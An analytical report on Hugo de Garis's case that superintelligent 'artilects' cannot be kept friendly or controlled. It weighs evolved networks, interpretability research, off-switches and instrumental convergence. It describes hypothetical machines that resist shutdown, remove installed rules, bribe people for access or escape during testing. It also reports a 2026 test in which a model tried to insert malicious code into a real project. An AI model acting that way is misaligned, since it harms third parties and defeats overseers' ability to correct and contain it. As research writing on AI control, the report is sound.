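# Hugo de Garis's argument that artilects cannot be kept reliably friendly or under human control

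## Who is Hugo de Garis, and what is an artilect?

Hugo de Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, is a retired computer scientist who spent about twenty years trying to build artificial brains using a computer version of natural selection. Since 1989 he has also argued that the distant successors of such machines could turn against people. He calls a machine vastly more intelligent than any human an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". He does not predict that artilects would exterminate humanity, but he argues that no one could ever be sure they would not.

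### Career

De Garis earned degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics and left Australia for England in the early 1970s. He tutored Cambridge undergraduates in mathematics, then worked in the computer industry in Brussels. At 40 he returned to university there for a doctorate in artificial intelligence, and in about 1989 he began to evolve neural networks. A neural network is a set of simple units, called neurons, that send numerical signals to one another. Each connection multiplies the signal by a number, its weight, and the weights together determine what the network does. The networks in his doctoral work had at most 16 neurons.

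In 1993 he joined ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto, and announced that he would build an artificial brain with a billion artificial neurons by 2001. Most people in the field were then working with tens or hundreds. De Garis (2001) recalled in *The Artilect War*, the draft of a later book, that colleagues laughed at him. He named the project CAM-Brain, after "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes its state at every clock tick according to its own state and its neighbours'. De Garis wrote rules under which trails of cells grew through the grid like nerve fibres and then carried signals. The two-dimensional version took about 11,000 rules and the three-dimensional one about 60,000. In 1996 a student, Felix Gers, devised a simpler model that would fit on reprogrammable chips, and an engineer in Colorado, Michael Korkin,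 built the machine.

The machine worked, up to a point. It could evolve a small network of about 1,000 neurons in a few seconds, and it had room to store 64,000 of these "modules". De Garis put the total at 75 million neurons, and thought that one order of magnitude short of a billion was "not bad". The more serious shortfall was that he had not yet built a brain with the machine: "I still do not have an artificial brain to show off to people," he wrote. In early 2001 his team was still evolving modules one at a time, for tasks such as detecting whether a line was moving up or down, and still had to join thousands of them by hand.

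By then he had moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which went bankrupt in 2001. He taught at Utah State University until 2006 and then at Wuhan and Xiamen in China. At Xiamen he directed the China-Brain Project, which had 3 million yuan over four years from 2008 to build a brain out of 15,000 evolved modules. He retired in 2010 but still speaks in public about the risks of superintelligent machines, most recently in a 90-minute interview announced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*

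### Evolutionary engineering

De Garis calls his method evolutionary engineering. The engineer repeatedly mutates candidates, tests them and keeps the best, without designing their internal structure. De Garis's first success with this method was a pair of stick legs that learned to walk across a computer screen.

Take a network of only two neurons. Each sends a signal to itself and to the other, which makes four connections and four weights. Write each weight as eight binary digits, and a string of 32 zeros and ones describes the whole network. (With 16 neurons there are 256 connections, so de Garis needed 2,048 digits.) Then:

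1. Generate 100 random strings and build the network that each one describes.
2. Let each network control the angles of the stick legs, and measure how far they walk in a fixed time.
3. Throw away the strings behind the shortest walks and copy the strings behind the longest.
4. Flip an occasional digit in the strings, or cut two strings at the same place and swap the ends.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new strings.

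Suppose one string makes the legs walk three steps and another makes them walk five. The second survives and is copied. In one copy, a flipped digit slightly changes a single weight, and the legs now walk six steps. That copy and its own copies gradually replace the parent. Most flips make the walking worse and disappear within a round or two, but after several hundred rounds the legs walk quite well.

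In this procedure, the engineer writes only the test, so nobody designs the weights. De Garis regarded this as the method's great strength and called it "complexity independence". Because the procedure needs only the scores, it can improve something more complicated than anything a person could design or understand. He also acknowledged that evolutionary engineering was "a black art" with no theory to guide it, and that some modules failed to evolve at all.

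Much of his later argument starts from this experience. The human brain has about a quadrillion connections. De Garis concluded that nobody could design a machine of that complexity from a blueprint, so its builders would have to evolve it and would not understand what they had made. The stick legs do not fully support his case. Nobody may know why a given set of weights produces a good gait, but anyone can watch the legs, and a person chose the test and could stop the run. De Garis worries about machines that take over this supervision too.

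### What de Garis means by an artilect

De Garis gave his clearest account in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), a philosophy paper he wrote in May 1989. It defined the artilect as highly intelligent and, at the limit, "ultra intelligent", meaning orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He called the dangerous kind the "Darwinian artilect". It experiments on its own structure and keeps the changes that succeed, so it carries out mutation, testing and selection on itself and also decides what counts as an improvement. He expected this process to speed up, since a smarter machine would be better at redesigning itself, and he doubted that any moral code its makers had installed would reliably survive the process.

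De Garis also wrote that an artilect is "by definition" beyond human control, so a machine that docilely obeys people is not an artilect. He accepted that people would build machines that were plainly intelligent and still totally obedient. If the definition already includes the loss of control, then "nobody can control an artilect" is true by definition, like "no bachelor is married", and gives no information about the world. A separate argument is needed to show that a machine far above human intelligence would have to be self-modifying and uncontrollable, or that somebody would build one that was.

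In the 2001 draft, de Garis introduced "artilect" as shorthand for a "godlike massively intelligent machine", but then used it more loosely, writing of "early artilects" that would clean houses and teach children. This report uses the word in its stronger sense, to mean a machine vastly more intelligent than any human, and the definition leaves open whether anyone could control it.

### How far above us? The hardware estimate

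De Garis often says that artilects could be "trillions of trillions" of times above the human level. The arithmetic behind the phrase is short. He set it out in a 2008 conference paper that shares its title with the book, de Garis's *The Artilect War*, beginning with the brain:

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections per neuron × 10 bits a second per connection = 10¹⁶ bits a second

For the machine he extrapolated Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. By about 2020, he reckoned, the trend would reach one bit of information on a single atom. An object that fits in the hand has roughly 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom can switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second, then:

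10²⁴ bits × 10¹⁵ switches a second = 10³⁹ bits a second

De Garis gives the result as roughly 10⁴⁰. Dividing that by the brain's 10¹⁶ gives his factor of 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion. For a computer the size of an asteroid, he put the factor at 10³⁶. Ordinary circuits packed so densely would explode from their own heat, so the device would also need "reversible" computing, which avoids the heat by never erasing information.

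The forecast was wrong, since memory chips in 2020 still used a great many atoms to store each bit. That upsets his timetable, which he relied on heavily because he expected molecular engineering to mature at about the same date and make the brain accessible to study.

The figure would have a deeper problem even if the chips had arrived on time. A processing rate measures how often bits change, not whether the changes accomplish anything, so 10²⁴ atoms flipping at random could reach the full 10³⁹ without any thought taking place. De Garis knew this. In the same 2008 paper he observed that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's 10¹⁶ and yet "far from being intelligent by human standards". He thought the missing element was knowledge of how the brain arranges its circuits, which neuroscience would one day supply. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*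 (de Garis, 2001), an essay from his time at Starlab, he had already called speed and size only "prerequisites" for massive intelligence. He nonetheless promises in the 2008 paper a section that "proves" artilects will have mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above ours, but the section gives only a ratio between two bit rates, one of them for a machine that nobody has built.

The size of the numbers hurt de Garis's credibility. When he tried to persuade the Princeton ethicist Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects, Singer replied that he could not decide whether the ideas were those of a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time". De Garis's main claim requires only a machine clever enough that people cannot follow what it is becoming, so it does not depend on the factor of 10²⁴.

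### The claim, from 1989 to 2008

De Garis has restated the argument many times. The first version, *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), appeared in the summer 1989 issue of *AI Magazine*, a journal for AI researchers. He predicted that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways. He expected global politics to then center on which species was to dominate the planet, and he asked for a world conference on the subject.

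In the 1990 paper, de Garis wrote that human beings "could never be sure of the attitudes of advanced artilects towards us", and that hostilities between the two therefore "cannot be excluded". His reasons were the machines' "unfathomable complexity" and their possible self-modification.

This is a claim about what people can know. It allows for artilects that are kind or that take no interest in us, and de Garis thought it more likely than not that they would leave the Earth to explore the cosmos. In the 2001 draft, he considered the hope that they would respect human beings as their parents. He answered that this "may be what happens" but that "you could not be certain" of it, and that they might equally come to regard people as people regard mosquitoes.

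"Cannot be excluded" is a weak claim by itself. Nobody can exclude that a newborn child will grow up to be a murderer, and people have children anyway. De Garis thinks artilects are different because the whole species is at stake and the machines would be too powerful for us to correct the mistake. In the 2001 draft, he has the opponents of artilects take the reasoning one step further. They argue that because nobody can attach a realistic number to the risk, nobody can rule out that it is substantial. That inference is sound, but it does not show that the risk *is* substantial, and de Garis does not say how probable the disaster is.

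De Garis's emphasis also shifted over the years. In 1990 his argument rested mostly on the machine that alters itself at random. His 2001 draft was published as a book in 2005, and his 2008 paper, which cites only that book, condenses the case. In that paper he argued that people will probably build artilects by evolutionary engineering, so their behaviour will be too complex to predict "and therefore potentially threatening". The 1990 reason does not apply to a machine that never rewrites itself, and the 2008 reason does not apply to one whose builders understand how it works, at least until it starts to change. In 2012 he used the argument against Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to benefit humanity and to stay that way as it improves itself.

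### Cosmists and Terrans

De Garis expects humanity to split in two over whether to build artilects. He calls those in favour Cosmists because they take the view of the cosmos. They see the artilect as the next step in evolution, something close to a god, and believe that refusing to build it would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. He calls those against Terrans ("Terras" in 1990), from the Latin for earth. They put the survival of the human species first and reason that the only way to eliminate the risk is never to build an artilect. A third group, the Cyborgs, would add artilect components to their own brains, and the Terrans would count them as enemies too. He predicts that the dispute will end late this century in an "artilect war" between the human camps that kills billions of people.

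De Garis says his own position is divided. In the 2001 draft, he wrote "So publicly I'm Terran" and, two sentences later, "Privately I'm Cosmist." In the essay of the same year, he answered the question of which side he was on with "I'm both", though he added that the extinction of humanity would be a lesser tragedy than the failure to create artilects. When he asked his lecture audiences to choose, he expected about one in ten people to side with the Cosmists, but the votes were close to even.

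De Garis therefore agrees with the Terrans that artilects could exterminate humanity, but rejects their conclusion that artilects should not be built. He defines a Cosmist as someone who accepts the risk of human extinction for the sake of building artilects. As he describes them, the two camps disagree about how much human survival is worth compared with a godlike machine, but neither believes that anyone can make the machine safe for certain. De Garis continued to build artificial brains. In 2001 he wrote that it would be "premature" to stop, because near-human intelligence was decades away and artificial brains would do a great deal of dull and dangerous work before then.

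## Why did he think built-in rules and outside controls would fail?

Critics often wrote to de Garis with simple ways to keep artilects safe. One suggested a bomb inside each machine, another wanted "respect for humanity" in its start-up code, and a third would simply keep it away from weapons. De Garis printed these letters in the 2001 draft and answered each of them. He did not think anyone could rely on such measures once machines reached human intelligence, and his reasons go back to the 1990 paper. Together the two texts give this argument:

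1. No engineer could work out in advance how to arrange as many connections as a brain has, so builders would have to evolve an artilect.
2. People can analyse an evolved circuit afterwards, but they cannot predict its behaviour from its structure.
3. An artilect would go on experimenting on its own structure and keep the changes that succeeded.
4. Those experiments could reach the parts of the machine that decide what counts as success, and also its "moral circuits". Nothing higher in the machine would check such changes.
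5. Any rule that people had installed could therefore disappear, and a clever machine could also remove it on purpose.
6. People could not make up for this from outside, because such a machine could get round an off-switch, a ban on weapons or a factory test.
7. So people could never be sure that an artilect would stay friendly.

Step 4 is the most important step in the argument. If steps 1 and 2 were true but the machine stopped changing when it left the factory, its makers would not understand it, but they could watch it for years and learn how it behaves. People come to trust a dog this way without knowing anything about its neurons. The machine might still surprise them in a situation that nobody had tried. If step 4 is also true, the years of watching are much less useful, because the machine has kept changing.

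### Why nobody could predict an evolved brain

De Garis based the first two steps on his own working habits. When he evolved a module, he usually did not try to find out how it worked. There were too many modules, each was hard to analyse, and joining them into a brain added further complexity. He allowed that a patient person might trace a single module step by step, but this would not help anyone design the next one, so the builder would still have to go back to mutation and testing. He wrote, "Analysis is possible, prediction is difficult." By his account, physicists called evolutionary engineers "ignorant" for building things they did not understand, and the engineers called the physicists "impotent" for avoiding anything as complicated as a brain.

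Step 1 is hard to reconcile with another of his forecasts. In the introduction to the same draft, he expected neuroscience to produce an "intelligence theory" that would explain, in terms of circuits, why Einstein's brain was so much smarter than most. Brain builders could then take "a more engineering approach". He repeated both forecasts in the 2008 paper. If the theory arrived, builders could deliberately design at least part of an artilect and would have some idea of what that part would do.

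People might be able to predict that a machine won't do something terrible even if they can't predict exactly what it will do. Nobody can reliably predict a strong chess program's next move, but everybody knows it will be legal, because the programmer wrote the rules of chess separately and the program chooses only among legal moves. De Garis would have to answer that an evolved brain has no separate place for such a rule, which is what he said about Asimov's laws, discussed below.

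### Gradient descent instead of evolution

De Garis was wrong about how people would build powerful neural networks. Developers train today's networks mainly by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a measured error. Evolution tries a random change and keeps it if the score improves. Gradient descent first calculates which way to change each weight:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

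The slope is the rate at which the error rises as the weight rises. For example, a network might have one weight, which multiplies its input. If the input is 2 and the right output is 6, the weight should be 3, but it starts at 1. The output is then 2, which is 4 too low, and squaring that gives an error of 16. The slope is −16, so a higher weight would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the error falls to 5.76. After another step, the weight is 2.28 and the error is about 2.07. An evolutionary engineer would have tried random weights, say 0.7 and 1.4, and kept 1.4 because its error is smaller. In a large language model, the same kind of calculation covers billions of weights at once.

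The calculation makes training far more efficient, but it does not show what the finished weights mean. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) describes neural networks as "trained on data, not programmed to follow rules". Researchers knew exactly what arithmetic each neuron performed but could not explain why the neurons together produced the behaviour they saw. De Garis's "must evolve" is therefore false, but step 2 requires only that an automatic search set the weights while people choose the measure of success, which is true of both methods.

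### Can anyone predict a network now?

Step 2 is a claim about what people can find out, so interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, can test it. A few years ago the results favoured de Garis. Single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and many researchers concluded that networks pack several concepts into each neuron because they have more concepts to represent than neurons. In 2023 an automated project at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

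Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative directions of each neuron's signal) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only about 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent jumbles turned out to be one idea that had spread during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

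*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, offers similar evidence. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John". They also found that a model usually stores a fact across many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact, so a researcher can still read it.

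These results concern analysis. The closest to prediction is in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe each one in plain language. Another model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a prediction, but it concerns one neuron and a passage the predictor already has. De Garis worried about what the whole machine would do in circumstances nobody had yet seen, and after it had changed.

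Explaining behaviour in terms of neurons may be harder in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to process one token (a word or piece of a word) almost as well as it does with all of them. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every neuron has a clear description, the explanation of a single step can get longer as models grow.

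Researchers have had some success finding a bad disposition before it causes trouble. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of altered models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Researchers had deliberately trained these behaviours into the models as a test. Neurons usually did worse at spotting harmful text, however, than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

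The laboratories themselves still treat prediction as an unsolved problem. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team said it had shifted from trying to fully understand networks to working on problems it could help with soon. One reason, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was the need to "anticipate how our training will shape model alignment in the future". Lindsey also reports a growing concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change of aim a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

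De Garis's sentence about analysis and prediction is still a fair description of the field, but he badly underrated analysis. He expected it to be a "mammoth task" of little use, and AI agents now do much of the tedious part. It is not yet known whether analysis will make prediction possible. His argument requires that it never will, and nothing a brain builder had experienced by 2001 could establish that.

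### The machine that judges its own changes

In the 1990 paper, de Garis gave a more general reason why installed values might not last. Any machine is finite, so its checks on itself must stop somewhere. The top level will consist of "givens", structures that govern everything else and that no higher structure checks. He asked how a Darwinian artilect, one that experiments on itself, could tell whether a change to its givens was an improvement.

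A household machine's top-level test might be how many minutes it saves its owner. The test works when the machine rewrites its cleaning routine, saves ten more minutes and keeps the new version. But suppose it then tries changing the test itself, so that it counts the minutes the machine spends running, whether or not anyone benefits. The change is bad by the old test, because the owner will save less time, but excellent by the new one, and the machine has no third test to decide between them.

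De Garis drew an analogy with biology. The only test of a mutation in an animal is whether its carriers survive and reproduce, and he thought it "just possible" that artilects would have no alternative to the same test. In that case, a moral code would last only as long as it helped the machine survive, or at least did not hinder its survival.

De Garis saw a difficulty with this himself. Selection by survival requires something to die, and an artilect might be practically immortal. A parent artilect could build a modified offspring, judge it a failure and try to destroy it, but the offspring might resist. If the failures lived on, they would use up scarce resources. Artilects could limit their experiments and stagnate, let new versions replace old ones, or emigrate into space. De Garis did not choose between these options. The choice matters because a parent that can destroy the offspring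 it rejects selects by its own standard, as a dog breeder does, and that standard might include kindness to people. Survival alone decides only when offspring can escape the parent's judgment. His remark about disobedient offspring therefore supports the conclusion better than his point about the missing judge.

He also did not address the simplest option, which is to let the old standard judge every proposed replacement. In the example, the household machine would reject the new test because it would leave the owner worse off. Defenders of Friendly AI rely on this possibility. De Garis thought of self-modification as "random and chancy", which would leave less room for such judgement. But he also suggested that artilects might discover new principles of intelligence and use them to redesign themselves, in which case they would not need to change at random. In 2001 he added that even artilects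 would probably not understand their own workings, because their structures would be too complex and would evolve at electronic speed.

He argued that people would be even worse placed. Understanding a change in an artilect's brain would take "a greater intellect than we possess", so they could only wait and see how it affected them. He moves too quickly here, because checking one property of a thing often takes much less ability than understanding or producing the whole, as with a finished sudoku. But checking an artilect this way would require a definition of "friendly to people" as exact as the sudoku rule "every row contains each digit once", and nobody has one that could be checked in a network's weights.

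### Asimov's laws and start-up code

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories Three Laws of Robotics, which included a ban on harming people. The letter-writer proposed a modern version, putting respect for humanity into the BIOS (the basic code a computer runs when it starts), and expected later generations of machines to copy it. De Garis had thought Asimov's laws naive when he first read them as a teenager, and as a brain builder he had three objections to any such scheme.

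His most basic objection was that engineers could not write a law against injuring people into an evolved brain, because no line of its code defines a person or an injury. Builders can instead test for the behavior and discard every candidate that harms a simulated person, just as de Garis discarded legs that fell over. Modern developers do something similar when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The result is a machine that behaved well in training, which is a weaker safeguard than the built-in laws of Asimov's robots. For example, in their second paper, Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which developers use to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

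His next objection was that mutation would alter the rule. Random changes to the instructions from which the circuits grow would produce circuits that behave differently. An engineer could protect some of the instructions from mutation, for example by freezing eight of the 32 digits that describe a two-neuron network, but the frozen part would still depend on changing parts to do its job. Suppose the frozen rule is "stop when the person-detector fires", and the detector gradually comes to respond only to people standing up. The rule would no longer protect anyone lying down, even though the rule itself had not changed.

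Finally, de Garis wrote that sufficiently clever artilects "could simply undo the human programming if they choose to". But being able to remove a rule does not give a machine a reason to remove it, and a machine that really respected humanity would have a reason to keep it. The objection therefore works only against a rule that conflicts with something else the machine is trying to do. The other two objections make such a conflict more likely, since they explain how a rule could fail to become part of the machine's aims or drift away from them.

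### Off-switches, withheld weapons and factory tests

De Garis conceded that a bomb or off-switch might work on a single isolated machine. If the intelligence was distributed over a network, people would have to destroy all of it, and they might depend on it too heavily to do so. He compared destroying it to losing the internet and all the world's computers overnight. He also argued that a smart artilect, "assuming it had a survival instinct", would have a strong motive to remove the switch and might bribe someone to help. The switch would also give it a reason to see people as a threat.

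De Garis does not explain in this reply where an artilect would get a survival instinct. Animals avoid death because those that did not avoid it left fewer descendants, but he selected his stick legs for walking, and they did not resist when he turned off the computer. The 1990 paper suggests that if survival became the only test of a change, artilects would tend to keep changes that made them protect themselves. His point about dependence is stronger because it does not require this instinct. People could come to depend on a machine too much to switch it off, even if it did not object.

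He gave a similar answer to the critic who would keep machines away from weapons. An artilect could trade enormously valuable discoveries for access, or win people over in some other way. Its owners could isolate it more strictly, but then it would be of little use to them, and they would have had no reason to build it. This trade-off is a real problem for anyone who hopes to contain a powerful machine. The rest of the reply again assumes that the artilect would have a motive to seek access, as de Garis half acknowledged by adding "if it really wanted to".

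Cosmists might propose testing each artilect in the factory before selling it, but de Garis expected the Terrans to raise two objections. First, household robots that learn from daily experience could pass the test and then learn something unfriendly at home. Second, testing a machine of human intelligence or above could itself be dangerous, because the machine might suddenly become far more intelligent and escape control during the test. The first objection is a mild form of step 4, and makers could meet it by freezing the machine after the test or retesting it after every change, as long as the machine allowed this.

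A test went wrong in a less dramatic way in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in later simulations the model frequently attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

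De Garis was right that a test can endanger people outside the laboratory. But the model did not suddenly become much more intelligent, and the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute has since strengthened how it isolates and monitors the models it tests. One quick containment does not show that such measures would always work, and De Garis doubted them for any machine of about human intelligence or above.

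## What does his comparison of humans with mosquitoes show?

De Garis usually compares people with insects to show why an artilect that nobody can predict might not be harmless. In the 1990 paper, he wrote that human beings have "no qualms about killing mosquitos or cattle", because these animals seem too inferior for anyone to question our power over them. He thought artilects might come to see people in the same way.

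De Garis gives the longest version of the comparison in the 2001 draft. When a mosquito lands on your forearm, he writes, you swat it as a pest, without stopping to think that it has billions of cells, each as complicated as a city, and that no scientist of the 20th century could have built it. He adds the ants that people tread on in the forest and the spiders they wash down the plughole. In the same chapter, he compares an artilect trying to talk to a person with a person trying to talk to a rock. Later, in an interview with Bruno Bayley for *Vice*, he imagined artilects removing the oxygen from the air because it damaged their circuits. He suggested that they would no more mean to kill us than he means to kill the bacteria in a carpet when he walks across it.

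### Indifference, pests and scarce materials

These comparisons describe different dangers. Someone walking through a forest has nothing against ants and does not look for them, so the number that die depends on the route. An artilect's indifference is dangerous only if it also does something that happens to kill people, such as removing the oxygen. The comparison with a rock suggests even less danger, since people leave most rocks alone unless they need stone.

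People kill mosquitoes because they bite. People might annoy an artilect too, perhaps by trying to switch it off or by building a rival. But a machine as far above us as we are above rocks would have little to fear from us, and the more helpless people are, the less reason it has to treat them as pests. De Garis's comparisons with mosquitoes and rocks therefore weaken each other.

The 1990 paper also describes competition for resources. If artilects had lost any built-in sympathy for people and the planet were short of materials, they might decide to reduce the "ecological load" by removing the "hungriest" of the inferior species, human beings. They would then have a reason to kill people who were neither in the way nor a nuisance. The paper's example of cattle is similar, since people kill cattle for their meat. De Garis says little about cattle, but the example is closer than the mosquito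 to what later writers feared.

### Why people do not exterminate apes

De Garis's own draft includes a good objection from a correspondent, who pointed out that people evolved past apes without acquiring any "inclination to exterminate apes". De Garis called this view naive because it relied on trusting machines that have evolved circuits. He added that people feel superior to cows, pigs and ducks, enjoy their taste and butcher them without a thought, "unless you are a vegan".

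The answer about trust does not address the objection that superiority alone gives no motive to kill. The example of farm animals does include a motive, but the exception for vegans weakens the example. A vegan and a butcher are equally far above a cow in intelligence, but they treat it differently because they care about different things. The gap in intelligence gives people power over the cow but does not determine how they use it.

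De Garis could have given a better answer by pointing to the other great apes. Every one of those species is endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear the forests where they live. People do this for meat, timber and land, though hardly anyone wants the apes gone.

He also complained that the correspondent had given artilects "too human an image". But the mosquito comparison has the same fault, because it gives a machine the human reaction to being bitten. He recognised this danger elsewhere in the draft, where he joked that dogs may think people look for bigger bones because people are bigger. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that an artificial mind need not care about food, injury, reputation or anything else that evolution has made animals care about, and that its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

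The comparison therefore shows that a powerful creature can destroy a weaker one without malice, but not that this is likely. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has used insects to argue the opposite. In remarks that a reader quoted under a 2016 blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, he said he expected very clever AIs to be interested mainly in one another, and noted that people leave ants alone, apart from the few that come indoors.

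### From indifference to harm

De Garis had not explained why a machine with no interest in people would do them serious harm. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro offered a reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess.

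Suppose the robot scores one point for every game it wins and expects to win 1,000 more. If its owner switches it off, it will win none. If it resists, it has one chance in ten of staying on:

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 points

A robot that always takes the action with the highest expected score will resist being switched off, even though nobody gave it a fear of death. This supplies a motive missing from de Garis's reply about off-switches, where he assumed a survival instinct.

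The robot would also seek computing power for its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors, according to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website. If the nearest computers run a hospital, the robot's score does not account for harm to the patients. A designer can counteract a drive, for example by deducting 200 points whenever the robot resists its owner. Resisting is then worth −100 points, so the robot lets itself be switched off. But that penalty does not protect the hospital, and the designer would have to foresee every such case or find a general way to make the robot care about people.

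Bostrom turned this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including survival, better technology and resources. Even a machine told to make just 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recount them repeatedly, if recounting had no downside and each recount made it slightly more certain that it had succeeded. Bostrom noted that humans might be threats to such a machine and that they "certainly constitute physical resources".

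Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in a passage that Caplan quotes. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible does not hate you, "but you're made out of atoms" that it could turn into paperclips, so it would make fewer if it left you alive. De Garis's passage about the "ecological load" is similar, but Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on a special shortage, because the machine can always use more material.

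The machine must also be strong enough to take what its goals require. Bostrom acknowledged that an agent with equally powerful rivals might not find expansion worthwhile. In his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, he argued that a single AI project could get far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world. In his review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) was persuaded that such a machine's goals should be designed with great care, but he thought the book "hardly settles" whether one project could get that far ahead.

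Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) with an argument closer to de Garis's own. Natural selection needs only variation, a way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread, and Hendrycks argued that competing AIs would meet these conditions. If one company's AI stops to ask people before it acts, while a rival's AI acts at once and earns more, other companies will copy the faster one. After many rounds, the AIs in use are those that gain influence and leave people out of decisions, even if none of them reasons about its own survival.

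In 1990 de Garis thought it "just possible" that survival would become the only test of an artilect's changes to itself. Hendrycks explained how competition could impose such a test from outside, even on machines that never rewrite themselves. At first, people decide which AIs to copy, and they could choose obedient ones, but Hendrycks expects that choice to put companies and armies at a disadvantage against their rivals. He does not think the outcome is inevitable, and he proposes safer motivations, limits on what AIs may do and institutions that reward cooperation.

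### Intelligence does not determine goals

Bostrom's other claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, nobody can count on artilects to become kind as they become more intelligent, or to respect people as their parents. De Garis had made a similar point in 1990, when he described human morality as merely the result of our biological evolution.

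But the thesis also counts against the mosquito comparison, because it implies that great intelligence guarantees neither kindness nor contempt. An artilect could be a trillion trillion times cleverer than we are and still care about human welfare more than anything else. Bostrom accepted that people might be able to build such a machine "through deliberate effort", though he thought one that cared only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't show how common either kind of machine would be.

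Some goals even conflict with the convergent ones. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

Caplan accepted Yudkowsky's point about atoms and agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he called this a "flimsy reason to worry", since no species is automatically nice. He thought the argument needed a different premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible too, but only because governments would build such machines on purpose. A reader replied that the paperclip machine is dangerous by accident, so anyone who accepts the example has a reason to worry even if no government is malicious. The reader was right, although one imagined machine does not show how often such accidents would happen.

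### Do all intelligent machines seek resources?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) made a more basic objection in *Superintelligence*, an essay named after Bostrom's book. Goertzel agrees with de Garis that machines could far surpass people. But he argued that Bostrom and Yudkowsky see every intelligent system as a "reward-maximizer", which pursues the highest possible score, and mistake the dangers of that design for dangers of AI in general. He preferred David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind organises itself and develops along with its surroundings. He also complained that people often treat arguments showing that a disaster is possible as if they showed that it is likely.

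Omohundro had already replied that the design does not matter, because inconsistent goals waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste money. A machine that improved itself would notice such flaws and remove them, so it would behave increasingly like a maximiser. Bostrom pointed out that an agent loses little by being inconsistent if it does not expect anyone to exploit it, and that removing every inconsistency takes effort. The pressure Omohundro described is therefore real, but it need not turn every mind into a maximiser.

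Goertzel's criticism therefore refutes the claim that all advanced AIs must seek unlimited resources. It is weaker against the more modest claim that a machine with any long project has some reason to stay switched on and gather what the project needs. Nor does it support a guarantee of safety, because a mind that keeps reorganising itself is much closer to de Garis's Darwinian artilect than a machine with a fixed score is. Goertzel himself concluded that the future is "wide-open, complex and uncertain".

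### Does an unknown risk mean "never build"?

One correspondent told de Garis that the world had more pressing problems. De Garis conceded that the chance of extermination "may be remote", but said that nobody could exclude it. He wrote that the Terrans would accept only a zero risk, and therefore no artilects, because the whole species was at stake.

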